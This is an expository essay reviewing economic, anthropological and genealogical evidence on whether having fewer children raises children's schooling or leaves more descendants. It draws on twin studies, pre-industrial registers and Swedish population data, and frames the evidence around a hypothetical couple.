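Bhalotra and Clarke, in *The Twin Instrument*, measured the bias with surveys from 68 developing countries, covering more than a million births. In families with at least three births, the estimated loss of schooling from the usual twin method was small and might have been due to chance. After they adjusted for the mother's health and education, the loss rose to 0.16 years per additional sibling and was unlikely to be due to chance. The true loss could be larger, since no survey records everything that affects a mother's health.

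| Study | Families | Change in older children's schooling per extra sibling, in years | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues | Norway, at least two births | +0.04 | −0.06 to 0.13 |
| Black and colleagues | Norway, at least three births | −0.02 | −0.10 to 0.07 |
| Angrist and colleagues | Israel, at least two births | +0.16 | −0.05 to 0.37 |
| Angrist and colleagues | Israel, at least three births | +0.07 | −0.08 to 0.22 |
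| Bhalotra and Clarke | 68 developing countries, at least three births, before adjustment | −0.10 | −0.24 to 0.05 |
| Bhalotra and Clarke | The same families, after adjustment | −0.16 | −0.29 to −0.03 |

The bias is probably too small to hide a large effect in Norway. About half of the shift in the developing countries came from adjusting for the mother's education, and the Norwegian study had already made that adjustment. The rest, about 0.03 years, came from adjusting for the measured aspects of health. Norwegian mothers may differ in other aspects of health, but the bias would have to be several times larger to bring the estimate near the raw figure of −0.18.

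The American evidence is less clear. In a sample of families with at least two births, the adjusted estimate was a loss of a tenth of a standard deviation in children's progress through school. This was twice the estimate for developing countries on the same measure, but the interval around the American estimate included zero.

### Forced and wanted births

An unplanned birth may affect a family differently from a planned one. Parents who decide on a third child can save for it, wait for a better job or move house first, but parents who unexpectedly have twins cannot. In *Small Family, Smart Family*, Black, Devereux and Salvanes tested this with the IQ scores of young Norwegian men. Twin births lowered the older children's scores, but the extra children that parents had after two of the same sex did not. According to IZA World of Labor, the results for education were similar in these men.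 They were born between 1967 and 1998, later than most people in the first Norwegian study.

Guo and colleagues explain why this might happen, using a model close to that of Becker and Lewis. An extra child makes quality more expensive, as in the original, but may also change how much parents value it. If having more children makes parents care more about each child's prospects, quality need not fall. The model also adds an effect that depends on how many children the parents wanted. A birth that takes them past that number leaves them worse off, as a cut in income would, and they spend less on each child. If the birth brings them closer to it, they are better off, as if their income had risen.

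China's one-child policy made it possible to test whether the effect of an extra child depends on whether the parents wanted one, because between 1979 and 1990 the policy applied to the Han majority but not to ethnic minorities. Han couples who wanted two children could legally have only one, unless they had twins. For most minority couples, twins meant one more child than they had planned. In the 1990 census, having a larger family because of twins significantly reduced the schooling of minority children but not of Han children. Before the policy, it had reduced the schooling of Han children too.

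The study also found that Chinese parents of twins worked more and spent less on themselves. Parents who protect their children's schooling this way take on much of the burden of an extra child themselves, which would not show up in a study of schooling alone.

For Lena and Jonas, studies of twins are a better guide than studies based on the sex of the first two children, because a twin birth can give a third child to parents who, like them, did not want one. But twin studies may still overstate how much a third child would harm the couple's two children, since a single baby would be less work than two at once and the couple would have some months to prepare.

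### Siblings and resources in Britain and Sweden

Other studies directly measure the resources parents have to divide. *Optimizing Modern Family Size* (Lawson and Mace, 2010) used a survey that followed families around Bristol from the early 1990s. Mothers rated how hard it was to afford food, clothing, heating, rent and things for the child, and these ratings were added into a score out of 15, which averaged about 3. After adjustment for income, housing and social support, mothers of two scored 0.28 points higher than mothers of one, and mothers of five or more scored 1.30 higher. In a related study of the same families, the number of children was the main influence on how much time parents spent caring for each child.

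The increase in hardship with each additional child depended on the family's income.

| Change in family size | Low income | Middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one child to two | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| From two to three | no clear increase | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| From three to four or more | no clear increase | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Mothers with degrees reported an even larger increase, 0.65 points, for a fourth child or more. Lawson and Mace explain the pattern by distinguishing basic resources from extras. The welfare state guarantees the basics, such as food, health care and schooling, even to large families. Parents have to pay for extras such as private lessons, help with a first home or an inheritance, and each child gets less of these in a larger family. Poor parents can afford few extras anyway, so they lose less by having another child. This could help explain why better-off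 parents stop earlier.

These scores measure how mothers felt, and a well-paid mother may call it hardship when she can't buy what her friends buy. The poorest mothers still reported far more hardship overall. The pattern also matches family size only loosely. A third child raised reported hardship more among middle-income mothers than among low-income mothers, yet the two groups had about the same number of children at the same age and level of education.

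Studies differ on whether the tradeoff between family size and children's outcomes is clearer in more or less advantaged families. Lawson and Mace cite an American study by Nathan Grawe in which large families reduced children's later incomes only if the parents were wealthy. But in Bhalotra and Clarke's American data, the tradeoff was clearer for children whose mothers had not gone to college. Both findings could be true, because Grawe measured adult income, which can reflect the extras that wealthy parents can buy, while Bhalotra and Clarke measured children's health and progress through school.

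In Sweden, Lawson and colleagues followed 10,939 people born at Uppsala's university hospital between 1915 and 1929. About 16 per cent of those without siblings went to university, compared with under 5 per cent of those with five or more. People with more siblings also had lower school marks and adult incomes, after adjustment for their parents' social class and the circumstances of the birth. Earlier work on the same people found that the children and grandchildren of those with more siblings were similarly disadvantaged, even after adjustment for family size in the intervening generations.

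These associations look much larger than the twin estimates, but the Swedish study had weaker controls. It sorted parents into five social classes and did not adjust for their education, which accounted for about half of the association in Norway. Birth order also mattered for some outcomes in Uppsala. A child's marks and chance of university fell more with older siblings than with younger ones, while income fell about equally with both. Smaller inheritances could explain the income result, as could differences between families that social class does not capture.

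### How large the effect is, and what follows for the three claims

One more sibling appears to have almost no effect on an older child's schooling in Norway and Israel, but to reduce it by roughly a tenth to a sixth of a year in developing countries. The effect is largest where parents have to pay for school. *The Quantity-Quality Tradeoff of Children in a Developing Country* (2007), a study of twins in the Chinese census, found a clearer loss in the countryside. IZA World of Labor reports that the birth of twins slowed older siblings' progress through school in Brazil, but also cites studies that found no effect on schooling in Mexico or sub-Saharan Africa. An extra sibling may have affected Mexican children less because the law required them to stay in school longer.

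Family size affects what parents provide more than how long children stay in school. In the United States, a twin birth made the oldest child 1.2 percentage points less likely to attend private school, but no more likely to repeat a grade. In Brazil, an extra sibling made boys aged 10 to 15 two percentage points more likely to work.

A small effect is compatible with the economic claim. Parents may cut back on lessons, space and their own time with each child, even if the children stay in school just as long. They may also believe that siblings put a child at a disadvantage, whether or not this is true. But a small effect does weaken the idea that smaller families were a major cause of rising education. At 0.16 years per sibling, a fall from six children to two would add about 0.6 years of schooling, less than the two years Norway added between 1959 and 1972 by changing its school-leaving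 law.

The mismatch claim fits a small effect well. If parents give up a third child for a benefit their other two barely receive, their concern for quality leaves them with fewer descendants and little gain. A small effect is harder for Kaplan's theory to explain, because the theory assumes that parents respond to the real returns on investment. He could reply that the returns come through inheritance and social position, which these studies hardly measure.

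The lineage claim needs a large effect, since two children must each have 50 per cent more children than they otherwise would to produce as many grandchildren as three. An extra fraction of a year at school is very unlikely to raise fertility that much, especially since better-educated women in Kaplan's American survey had fewer children. Inheritance is a more plausible cause. Parents who leave €300,000 can give two children €150,000 each but three only €100,000 each. That 50 per cent difference is large enough if people have children in proportion to their wealth.

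Few sibling studies follow the older children long enough to count their children, but the Israeli study offers an early indication. Angrist and colleagues found that an extra sibling made firstborns about 8 percentage points more likely to have had a child by the time of the census. Most were still young, so they may only have started having children earlier, and the result came mainly from families with two boys or two girls. In families with at least three births, the effect was close to zero. None of these estimates suggests that people with fewer siblings have more children, which the lineage claim requires.

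## Did having fewer children leave more descendants before modern times?

Even if small families bring no extra descendants in Norway or Israel now, they may have done so in the past. If parents who stopped early once left more descendants than their neighbours, selection would have favoured the traits that led them to stop, and Lena and Jonas could have inherited those traits. Their small family would then be the result of an old adaptation working in a new setting. Researchers have looked for evidence of such an advantage among hunter-gatherers, herders and farmers, and in church registers from before industrialization.

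### More births, more survivors

The long gaps between !Kung births first suggested that women could leave more descendants by having fewer children. The anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones found that !Kung children were much more likely to die when births came close together. But Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder report that later researchers, who compared women by the number of children they had over a lifetime, did not find lower child survival in larger families, even among the !Kung. A woman can have a large family without short gaps between births. If she gives birth every four years from age 19 to 43, she has seven children.

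Household surveys provide much larger samples. Lawson, Alvergne and Gibson (2012), in *The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival*, analysed 163,827 births from surveys conducted in 27 sub-Saharan African countries between 2003 and 2008. They adjusted for the mother's age, height, schooling, wealth and marital status, and for whether she lived in a town. With each additional birth, the odds that any one of a mother's children would reach age five fell by 14 per cent. The odds are the number of children who survived for each one who died, which was 5.9 in the whole sample.

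This tradeoff is clear, but it is too weak to give small families more surviving children. If a mother of six faces the average odds, each child has an 85.5 per cent chance of reaching age five, so on average 5.1 of the six survive. With a seventh birth, each child's chance drops to 83.5 per cent, but on average 5.8 of the seven survive. If the odds keep falling at the same rate, the number of survivors rises until the sixteenth birth.

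Lawson and colleagues did a similar calculation for mothers in different circumstances. In Mali, where child mortality was highest, they predicted that the number of births leaving the most surviving children would be about 14 for tall, educated, well-off women in towns and about 19 for short, uneducated, poor women in the countryside. These are extrapolations, since fewer than 5 per cent of the mothers had more than ten births. But national averages ranged from 3.3 to 7.3 births per woman, far below the predicted best numbers.

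The true tradeoff is probably not much stronger than the calculated one. When the researchers adjusted for younger siblings, who include any children who replaced one that died, the drop in the odds shrank from 14 to 10 per cent per birth. Adjusting for the mothers' wealth and other circumstances also slightly weakened the tradeoff.

The tradeoff was steeper in countries where fewer children died. An additional birth lowered a child's odds of survival by 11 per cent in Chad and by 19 per cent in Lesotho. Lawson and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why births fall after child deaths do. But the incentive to have fewer births is small when measured in surviving children. In Zimbabwe, the average odds of survival were 15.9 to 1, and even a 19 per cent drop would lower a child's chance of survival only from 94.1 to 92.8 per cent. A mother who had five births instead of four would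 still gain almost one surviving child on average.

The one known exception is the Dogon of Mali. Beverly Strassmann and a colleague found that each additional child in a Dogon family raised the odds of a child's death by 26 per cent, and estimated that 83 per cent of the women had the number of births that left the most children alive at age ten. The sample was small, but the researchers followed families over time and measured more about them than most other researchers have. Equally careful studies elsewhere might find more exceptions.

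### Brothers and inherited land

Children who survive may still compete for what they need to marry. Monique Borgerhoff Mulder found this among the Kipsigis, who farm and keep livestock in Kenya, and Ruth Mace found it among the Gabbra, the camel herders on whom she based her model of family size. In both groups, men with more brothers had fewer children. Daughters did not inherit, and having more sisters either made no difference to them or helped.

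Men with many brothers may also differ from other men in ways that fieldworkers do not record. Mhairi Gibson and Eshetu Gurmu found a better comparison in rural Ethiopia. *Inequality in the household and rural–urban migration in Ethiopian farmers* describes how the government confiscated farmland after the revolution and periodically redistributed it according to family size until the early 1990s. Since then the state has owned the land, but farmers can pass on the right to use it.

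Gibson and Gurmu compared families who had taken part in the land redistribution with families in which sons depended on inheriting. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder report that siblings had little effect on how many children people had in the first group. In the second, men with more older brothers had smaller farms and fewer children. *Applying Evolutionary Anthropology* also describes siblings as more cooperative where the government had distributed the land. Officials did not choose the families at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that brothers are not a burden everywhere.

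Inherited wealth matters because it does not grow with family size, unlike the food and help that siblings give each other. The !Kung have almost nothing to inherit, and among them people with more siblings had more children of their own.

Competition between brothers also hurts the brothers more than it hurts their parents. If two brothers would have six children each but three would have only five each, a third son leaves each of his brothers with one fewer child but gives their parents 15 grandchildren instead of 12. Another son leaves parents with fewer grandchildren only if he reduces his brothers' combined number of children by more than the number he has himself.

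That could happen if parents split a small farm equally among their sons, but they commonly left the land to only some of them, a strategy that Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder call "heirs and spares". Suppose a farm can support two married sons, and sons without land never marry. The table shows how many sons inherit on average, depending on the risk that a boy dies before he can inherit.

| Sons born | Heirs if 30 per cent of boys die | Heirs if 1 per cent die |
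|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.98 |
| 3 | 1.76 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.91 | 2.00 |

If a farm has room for only two heirs and boys often die, a third son adds 0.36 of an heir on average. Parents who stopped at two would leave fewer grandchildren, unless raising a third son took so many resources that his brothers suffered. When nearly all boys survive, a third son adds almost no heirs, but he would still bring his parents grandchildren if he could start a family without land.

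Younger children could fare badly under this arrangement. *Are elder siblings helpers or competitors?* reports that, in a population where the eldest son inherited most of the wealth, men and women had fewer children if they had more elder siblings of their own sex. For men, this was partly because they married later. Among the Rendille of Kenya, custom barred some people from marrying at all. Evidence that parents sacrificed some children's prospects counts against the idea that they limited births to give every child a good start.

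### Grandchildren in Finnish parishes

The number of grandchildren a woman has reflects the combined effects of survival, marriage and inheritance. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, traced 437 women born between 1709 and 1815, their 2,888 children and their 6,470 grandchildren through the registers of four Finnish parishes, and grouped the women by whether their husbands owned land. Crops often failed in these years, and the women had neither modern medicine nor effective contraception.

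| | Landless families | Landowning families |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 248 | 189 |
| Average births | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Average number of children who became parents | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Average grandchildren | 12.3 | 18.2 |
| Change in grandchildren per birth with each additional birth | −0.12 | close to zero |

In both landowning and landless families, children with more siblings were less likely to survive and become parents. In landowning families, those who did become parents had more children if their mothers had had many, which made up for the losses. This did not happen in landless families, so each additional birth brought fewer grandchildren than the one before, especially after about the seventh.

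Gillespie and colleagues call this convincing evidence of a tradeoff, but landless women with more births still had more grandchildren in total, up to a point. A landless woman with 6.6 births, the average for the whole sample, had about 1.9 grandchildren per birth, or 13 in all. If the number per birth fell by 0.12 with each additional birth, a woman with two births had about 2.5 per birth, or five in all, and a woman with ten had about 1.5 per birth, or 15 in all. The total would stop rising at about eleven births.

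The tradeoff was also steeper for the poor, which fits Rogers's model. Similarly, Kipsigis women with more than six or seven children who survived to age five had a lower return in grandchildren, and the effect was strongest in the poorest families.

Owning land did create rivalry between siblings. *Resources modify the associations between kin and fertility in historical Finland* links having more siblings to later marriage, mostly among landowners' children. But among women from landowning families, those with many younger sisters had more children once they married. Siblings could therefore delay a marriage without reducing the parents' total number of grandchildren.

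### Early Quebec

The main evidence that moderate fertility once led to more descendants comes from Quebec, where parish registers cover nearly everyone from the start of French settlement. In *The Biocultural Origins of Human Capital Formation*, Galor and Klemp (2014) used a genealogy of 471,412 people to count the descendants, over four generations, of 3,798 men and women born in the colony before 1686. These people had 9.7 children on average, of whom 4.6 lived to 40.

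Wealth could again distort a simple comparison of large and small families, and so could births that replaced dead children. Galor and Klemp therefore compared couples by the time from their wedding to their first birth. People in early Quebec married to have children, and few brides were already pregnant, so the wait depended partly on a couple's fecundity and partly on luck. The sample included only people whose first child was born within the two years that began 38 weeks after the wedding.

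Couples who conceived quickly may also have been younger, richer or from healthier families. To reduce the effect of such differences, Galor and Klemp adjusted for age at marriage, year of birth, literacy and several other characteristics, and compared people descended from the same mother. The most successful couples in the long run had their first child 65 weeks after marriage, slightly later than the median of 53 weeks. The table compares them with those whose first child was born 38 weeks after marriage.

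| Descendants | Difference for a first birth at 65 weeks instead of 38 |
|---|---|
| Children | −0.3 |
| Grandchildren | +0.4 |
| Great-grandchildren | +8.4 |
| Great-great-grandchildren | +15.7 |

People near the optimum had roughly 300 great-great-grandchildren, so the gain was about 5 per cent. Their children were more likely to marry, married younger and were more often literate. A comparison of all the founders, instead of only those with the same mother, gave a best wait of about 1.4 years, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 1.2 to 1.6.

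Galor and Klemp stress that a tradeoff alone would not produce this result. Parents who have 1 per cent more children end up with fewer descendants only if the number of children each child has falls by more than 1 per cent. In Quebec, the couples who waited longer had about 3 per cent fewer children, and each of those children led to about 8 per cent more great-great-grandchildren.

The gain appeared a generation later than the simplest version of Galor and Klemp's theory implies. In that version, better-educated children can afford larger families, so the whole proportional gain should appear among the grandchildren. But the extra 0.4 of a grandchild was less than 1 per cent of the usual number, and the estimated effect was not statistically significant. Galor and Klemp also describe a version in which educated parents educate their own children better, which would spread the gain over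 more generations.

The larger difficulty for the adaptive reading is that these couples did not choose smaller families. A first birth at 65 weeks means conception took about half a year. Galor told Kimball (2019), in *Evolutionary changes played a crucial role in industrialization, study finds*, that nature had selected people predisposed to invest in their children, as in his model with Moav. The registers do not record such a predisposition. They show that children did better when their parents conceived slightly less easily, which could happen whether or not the parents cared more than most about each child.

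Galor and Klemp (2019), in *Human genealogy reveals a selective advantage to moderate fecundity*, conclude that selection lowered fecundity in Quebec between 1608 and 1800. Any such decline was probably slow, because their earlier analysis found that genes accounted for only about 4 per cent of the differences in the time from marriage to first birth. The settlers also had unusually plentiful land. Galor and Klemp compare them to early humans spreading into new territory, but most farmers in Europe and Asia lived in crowded places.

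Work on other populations gives some support for an advantage to moderate fecundity. Kimball reports that Galor and Klemp had similar preliminary results for Britain between 1541 and 1871, and *Evolutionary advantage of moderate fertility during Ming–Qing China* (2025) draws on family genealogies from 1300 to 1920. *The effective family size of immigrant founders predicts their long-term demographic outcome* (Labuda, Harding and colleagues, 2022) followed the lines of Quebec settlers down to couples who married between 1931 and 1960. The number of a settler's children who married best predicted how many descendants the settler had. This is compatible with an advantage for moderate fecundity, since a couple could have fewer births but more children who married. But it also means that a long-lasting line usually began with many children who married.

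### How moderate was moderate?

In Quebec, one of the most fertile populations on record, couples with nine or ten births left the most descendants. The most successful couples had only 0.3 fewer children than those who conceived fastest. Lena and Jonas have two children. Since fewer than half of the Quebec children lived to 40, it is fairer to compare survivors. Even then, each of Lena and Jonas's children would need to leave more than twice as many descendants as each surviving Quebec child to match the total.

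Spacing births, or stopping when a ninth child would endanger the others, may well have raised fitness. But none of these studies found an advantage for people who had two children when they could have raised five. Someone who thinks low fertility is adaptive could argue that selection shaped a flexible response rather than a fixed number of children, and that two is the best number in a modern city like Hamburg. That would be true only if wealth and education led to more descendants there, as they often did before industrialization.

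Ohler (2026), in *Selection and evolutionary growth in pre-industrial Germany*, studied 10,323 couples who married between 1600 and 1850 in the rural principalities of Wittgenstein. Couples with high-status occupations had one to two more surviving children than the others. They had more births, mainly because the wives married younger, but their children were no more likely to survive. This fits the assumption behind the mismatch claim that pursuing status and having children once went together.

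Ohler then simulated whether families who invested more in fewer children could have spread under these conditions, as Galor and Moav propose. They could if the investment raised their children's incomes enough to pay for more births than the parents had given up, and if children reliably inherited the preference for investing. But status faded quickly. Sons kept on average about 63 per cent of their fathers' advantage, which leaves a quarter of it after three generations. The small-family line in the two-class example, which needed six generations to catch up, would by then have about 6 per cent of its original advantage left.

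## Do small families leave more descendants today?

With their small family, Lena and Jonas can end up with more descendants than the neighbours only if their descendants have more children per head than the neighbours' descendants do. Population registers in Sweden and elsewhere now cover enough generations for researchers to check whether this happens in rich countries.

### How large the advantage must be

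Suppose that one couple has n children and another has N, and that in every later generation the smaller family's descendants have r times as many children per head as the larger family's. After g further generations, the two lines are the same size if

r^g = N / n

Lena and Jonas have two children and their neighbours have four, so N/n is 2. For Lena and Jonas to have as many descendants as their neighbours after three further generations, r must be the cube root of 2, or about 1.26. If the neighbours' descendants have an average of 1.5 children, Lena and Jonas's must average about 1.9 in each of those generations. The table shows how many more children per head the smaller family's descendants need.

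| Further generations | Two children against four | Two children against three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 2 | 41 per cent | 22 per cent |
| 3 | 26 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 5 | 15 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 10 | 7 per cent | 4 per cent |

The modest figures in the lower rows depend on the advantage never fading. Sons in Ohler's German registers kept about 63 per cent of their fathers' advantage in status. If an advantage in fertility faded at the same rate, Lena and Jonas's children would need a starting advantage of about 39 per cent over the neighbours' children for the line to catch up after three generations. If they started with less than about 28 per cent, it would never catch up.

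Inherited money is diluted in the same way. Suppose each couple leaves €300,000, and every heir splits what they received between two children. Lena and Jonas's children get €150,000 each and their great-grandchildren €37,500, while the neighbours' great-grandchildren get €18,750. By then the gap is less than €20,000 per person. Each great-grandchild also has three other pairs of great-grandparents, who may have left more or less than either couple.

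### Grandchildren in Albuquerque, the army and the royal houses

Kaplan and his colleagues tested the lineage claim in 1995 using their short interviews with 7,107 men in Albuquerque. Their model predicted that men with few children would have the most grandchildren, because each child would get more schooling, earn more and be able to raise a larger family. The men most often had two children, but Kaplan and Lancaster report that those with more than twelve had the most grandchildren.

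Children from larger families had less education and lower earnings, as the model assumed. But people who earned less did not have fewer children, so the children's lower income did not reduce the number of grandchildren their parents had. Kaplan and Lancaster add that higher earners in rich societies have no more children than other people, even in well-controlled studies. The lineage claim holds only if success leads to more births, and in Albuquerque it did not.

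Interviews with men are an imperfect way to count descendants. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II* (Stulp, Sear and colleagues, 2016) analysed an American survey in which women reported about 7 per cent more surviving children than men did. Men probably leave out some children from earlier relationships, and they may know even less about those children's own families. Errors of this size could obscure a small difference, but they could hardly make the number of descendants appear to peak at more than twelve children if the true peak were at two.

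Mueller (2001), in *Is There a Stabilizing Selection Around Average Fertility in Modern Human Populations?*, looked for the same peak in very different families. Stabilizing selection favours a middle value of a trait over both extremes, so here people with an average number of children would leave the most descendants. Mueller counted the children and grandchildren of West Point's class of 1950, retired American non-commissioned officers, and physicians in East and West Germany. He also followed European royal families over four generations.

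In these data, the people with the most children had the most descendants, and the gain from each additional child did not shrink as families grew. Mueller found this both with fitness measures that allow for chance and with simpler ones that do not. Officers of one graduating class, or doctors in one country, have similar education and pay, so differences in wealth are less likely to hide a tradeoff than in a sample of the whole population. Royal families had titles and estates to pass on, so if concentrating an inheritance on a few heirs produced more descendants anywhere, it should have done so among them.

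### Four generations in Uppsala

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, studied a more typical population than soldiers, doctors or princes. They started with every live birth at Uppsala's university hospital between 1915 and 1929, the same source Lawson and colleagues used for their sibling study. They followed 13,672 people and used national registers to find all their registered biological descendants born by the end of 2009. Only about 4 per cent of the original group were lost to follow-up.

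Hospital and census records gave the number of children in the household where each person grew up and the occupation of the household's head. The people born in Uppsala had 1.7 children on average, compared with 3.2 for their parents, so the study covers Sweden's move to small families. Goodman and colleagues adjusted their comparisons for the mother's age and marital status, birthweight and several other circumstances of the birth.

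People who grew up in small families had clear advantages. The table gives these in standard deviations, a measure of how much people vary on each outcome.

| Outcome for people born 1915–1929 | Parents had one or two children rather than seven or more | Parent in a higher white-collar job rather than unskilled manual work |
|---|---|---|
| School marks | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Going to university | 0.96 | 1.41 |
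| Family income | 0.21 | 0.77 |

The figure of 0.96 for university means people from the smallest families had nearly six times the odds of attending. Family size mattered most among children of white-collar parents. Some of the advantage reached later generations. People whose great-grandparents had seven or more children got school marks 0.21 standard deviations lower than people whose great-grandparents had one or two. But the original family's size accounted for 2 per cent of the differences in university attendance among the children, 1.1 per cent among the grandchildren and only 0.3 per cent among the great-grandchildren.

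To see whether these advantages turned into descendants, Goodman and colleagues counted children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren, and also estimated each person's long-run fitness. For every living descendant, they worked out how many more children someone of that age and sex, with that many children already, could expect at Sweden's birth and death rates in 2009. They multiplied this by the share of genes the descendant had inherited from the original person, which is a half for a child, a quarter for a grandchild and an eighth for a great-grandchild. Someone with two grandchildren who could each expect one more child, and four great-grandchildren who could each expect 1.9, would score

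2 × 1 × 0.25 + 4 × 1.9 × 0.125 = 1.45

The next table compares people from families of seven or more with people from families of one or two. A positive number means those from the large families had more.

| Measure, per person born 1915–1929 | Difference in standard deviations | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Children | +0.05 | −0.02 to 0.11 |
| Grandchildren | +0.11 | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| Great-grandchildren born by 2009 | +0.24 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
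| Estimated fitness | +0.12 | 0.05 to 0.18 |

For the lineage claim to hold, these numbers would have to be clearly negative, because each person from a small family would need more descendants to make up for there being fewer of them, but all four are positive. The gap in the last generation is exaggerated, since people from large families had children slightly earlier and more of their great-grandchildren had been born by 2009. Even without that row, people from large families had, on average, at least as many descendants each as people from small ones. Parents of seven therefore had at least three and a half times as many grandchildren and great-grandchildren as parents of two.

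The same pattern holds when people born in Uppsala are compared by how many children they had. Those with more children had more grandchildren, in a nearly straight line across the whole range. *Social and biological determinants of reproductive success in Swedish males and females* (Goodman and Koupil, 2009) found this for men and women separately. The number of children correlated at 0.84 with estimated fitness, and the number of grandchildren at 0.97.

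One result does favour the lineage claim. Men from higher-status homes had more children than men from poor ones, mostly because fewer of them stayed childless, and this link was stronger for people from small families. But the advantage lasted only one generation. The grandchildren of high-status parents had no more children than other people, and the great-grandchildren had fewer by 2009, largely because they were younger and started having children later. The small families had still not begun "cashing in" by then, as Colleran put it, and Collins, in *Socioeconomic status versus fitness*, calls the high-status families' strategy maladaptive.

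### Could a real cost be hidden?

These studies compare different families, without the natural experiments that economists have used to study schooling. Parents who want many children may pass on that wish. If growing up with many siblings reduced a person's number of children by 0.3, but the inherited wish raised it by 0.4, researchers would see a gain of 0.1 and miss the reduction.

Small families would leave more descendants only if an extra child greatly reduced the number of children its siblings went on to have. If three siblings have 1.7 children each, their parents would have had more grandchildren by stopping at two only if the first two would then have had more than 2.55 children each. The third child would have to have reduced their fertility by more than a third. The Israeli researchers who used twin births and the sex of the first two children found no sign that an extra sibling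 made firstborns less likely to have had a child.

Using two centuries of Icelandic genealogies, Lynch (2016), in *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland*, found that having more siblings lowered a person's fitness, and that each additional sibling shortened the average lifespan. He attributes parents' influence on their children's fitness to resources or care rather than genes. Yet *The impact of parental investment on lifetime reproductive success in Iceland* reports a correlation of 0.63 between the number of children and the number of grandchildren among Icelanders born between 1700 and 1920. As in the African and Finnish records, having more siblings was a disadvantage, but larger families still generally led to more descendants.

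### Lines that die out

Some defenders of small families care more about the risk of having no descendants than about the average number. Kolk and Skirbekk (2022), in *Fading family lines*, measured that risk for 5,850 people born between 1885 and 1899 in the Skellefteå region of northern Sweden. By 2007, 48 per cent of them had no living descendants. The risk was highest for people who had few children, and early death was another leading cause. Nearly everyone who had grandchildren also had great-grandchildren.

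People in the highest and lowest occupational groups were more likely to leave no descendants than those in between. In sciencenorway.no's *More than half of us may end up without descendants*, Skirbekk names childlessness and low fertility as the main reasons family lines end, then and now. About a quarter of the people in the study never had children. Infant deaths were much more common than today but were not a decisive factor.

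Wealth can make a family line less likely to die out if it makes childlessness less likely. Nearly 25 per cent of men and 15 per cent of women in Norway have no children, or about one person in five. If siblings' chances are independent, two siblings have a 4 per cent risk of both staying childless, and four siblings have a 0.16 per cent risk of all staying childless. For Lena and Jonas's line to be as safe as the neighbours' in this generation, each of their children's risk of childlessness would have to fall from 20 per cent to 4 per cent. Nothing in the Swedish registers suggests that status makes such a large difference.

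### Selection now under way

If people with more children leave more descendants, any inherited trait that leads to larger families should be spreading. To look for this in living populations, geneticists combine many genetic variants into a *polygenic score*, weighting each variant by its small statistical association with a trait such as years of schooling. They then check whether people with high scores have more or fewer children.

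In British data, as in several other samples, people with genetic variants that predict more schooling tend to have slightly fewer children. Researchers have extended the comparison back a generation by using people's sibling counts to work out how many children their parents had, although this leaves out everyone in that generation who had none. One possible explanation, from the economists' theory, is that variants that help people earn more also make their time more expensive.

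Education has risen despite selection against these variants, because the effects are small and the expansion of schools has raised education far faster than selection could lower it. The scores also reflect some of the circumstances in which people grew up, since parents provide both genes and homes. For the lineage claim, the direction of selection matters more than its size. If better-educated lines gained descendants, variants associated with more schooling should be staying as common or becoming more common.

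These comparisons count children, so they could miss a gain that appears in later generations. In a twin study described in Medical Xpress' *Researchers find genetic link between number of children and grandchildren produced* (2014), the family influences on the number of children and on the number of grandchildren overlapped completely. If some families had inherited a tendency to have few children but many grandchildren, the overlap would have been incomplete. The researchers warned against extending the result to other kinds of societies.

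The direction of the link between success and fertility varies from place to place. Swedish men with higher incomes and better scores on the army's cognitive tests have more children, largely because more of them marry, and the pattern also holds when brothers are compared with each other. The lineage claim needs a link of this kind, which Kaplan's team did not find in Albuquerque. But the Swedish evidence does not show that the men did well because they had few siblings, or that they have enough extra children to make up for the siblings their parents did not have.

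Selection for larger families could eventually raise fertility again, but people disagree about whether it will. Suppose 5 per cent of a population belongs to a group whose couples have four children, while other couples have 1.5. Whether fertility rises depends on how many of the group's children have large families themselves.

| Generations from now | Group's share if all its children keep the habit | Total population (now = 100) | Group's share if half do | Total population (now = 100) |
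|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 per cent | 81 | 6 per cent | 81 |
| 3 | 50 per cent | 80 | 9 per cent | 57 |
| 5 | 88 per cent | 183 | 12 per cent | 43 |

If every child keeps the habit of having four children, the population is growing again within four generations. If half leave it, the group stays the same size, because the two children in each family who keep the habit only replace their parents. The total population then settles at about a quarter of today's. The dispute therefore depends on the proportion of children who keep the habit, which can change as quickly as religious observance or city life does.

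The evidence on how strongly fertility runs in families is mixed. In Iceland, the genealogists found no overall correlation between parents' and children's family sizes for people born between 1700 and 1919, but a correlation of 0.19 between full siblings. The Danish twin comparisons that Galor and Moav cite showed a genetic influence. Americans from larger families have more children, but *American Fertility Still Runs in Families* estimates that less than four years of cultural change towards smaller families offsets the effect of one extra sibling. At that pace, cultural change over a 28-year generation would offset the effect of more than seven.

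Neither side of this dispute supports the lineage claim. People who expect a reversal think large families will have the most descendants, while those who doubt it think many of those descendants will have small families too. That would slow the growth of the large-family lines but give the small-family lines no advantage.

### Could the benefit still lie ahead?

Small families might still leave more descendants after more than four generations, since the gain in early Quebec was larger among great-great-grandchildren than among grandchildren. But if their lines are going to catch up, the gap per head should start to narrow at some point. In Uppsala, the schooling advantage of small families shrank with each generation, while people from large families kept a small lead in descendants.

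Descendants also need to be counted for only a limited number of generations. Ten generations back, everyone's family tree has 1,024 places, about one for each person in a village of 1,000. By then the surviving lines have mixed so thoroughly that each founder's share of the village's genes hardly changes any more. This takes longer in larger populations and where people marry within their own class.

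Young, Chesterton and colleagues (2023), in *The long-lasting legacy of reproduction*, studied two Swiss parishes and estimated what share of the local gene pool in 1990 came from each of 2,230 people born between 1575 and 1734. The number of children a person had predicted this share without bias, so children from large families did not, on average, contribute less each than children from small ones. The number of children explained 30 per cent less of the variation in this share than the number of grandchildren did.

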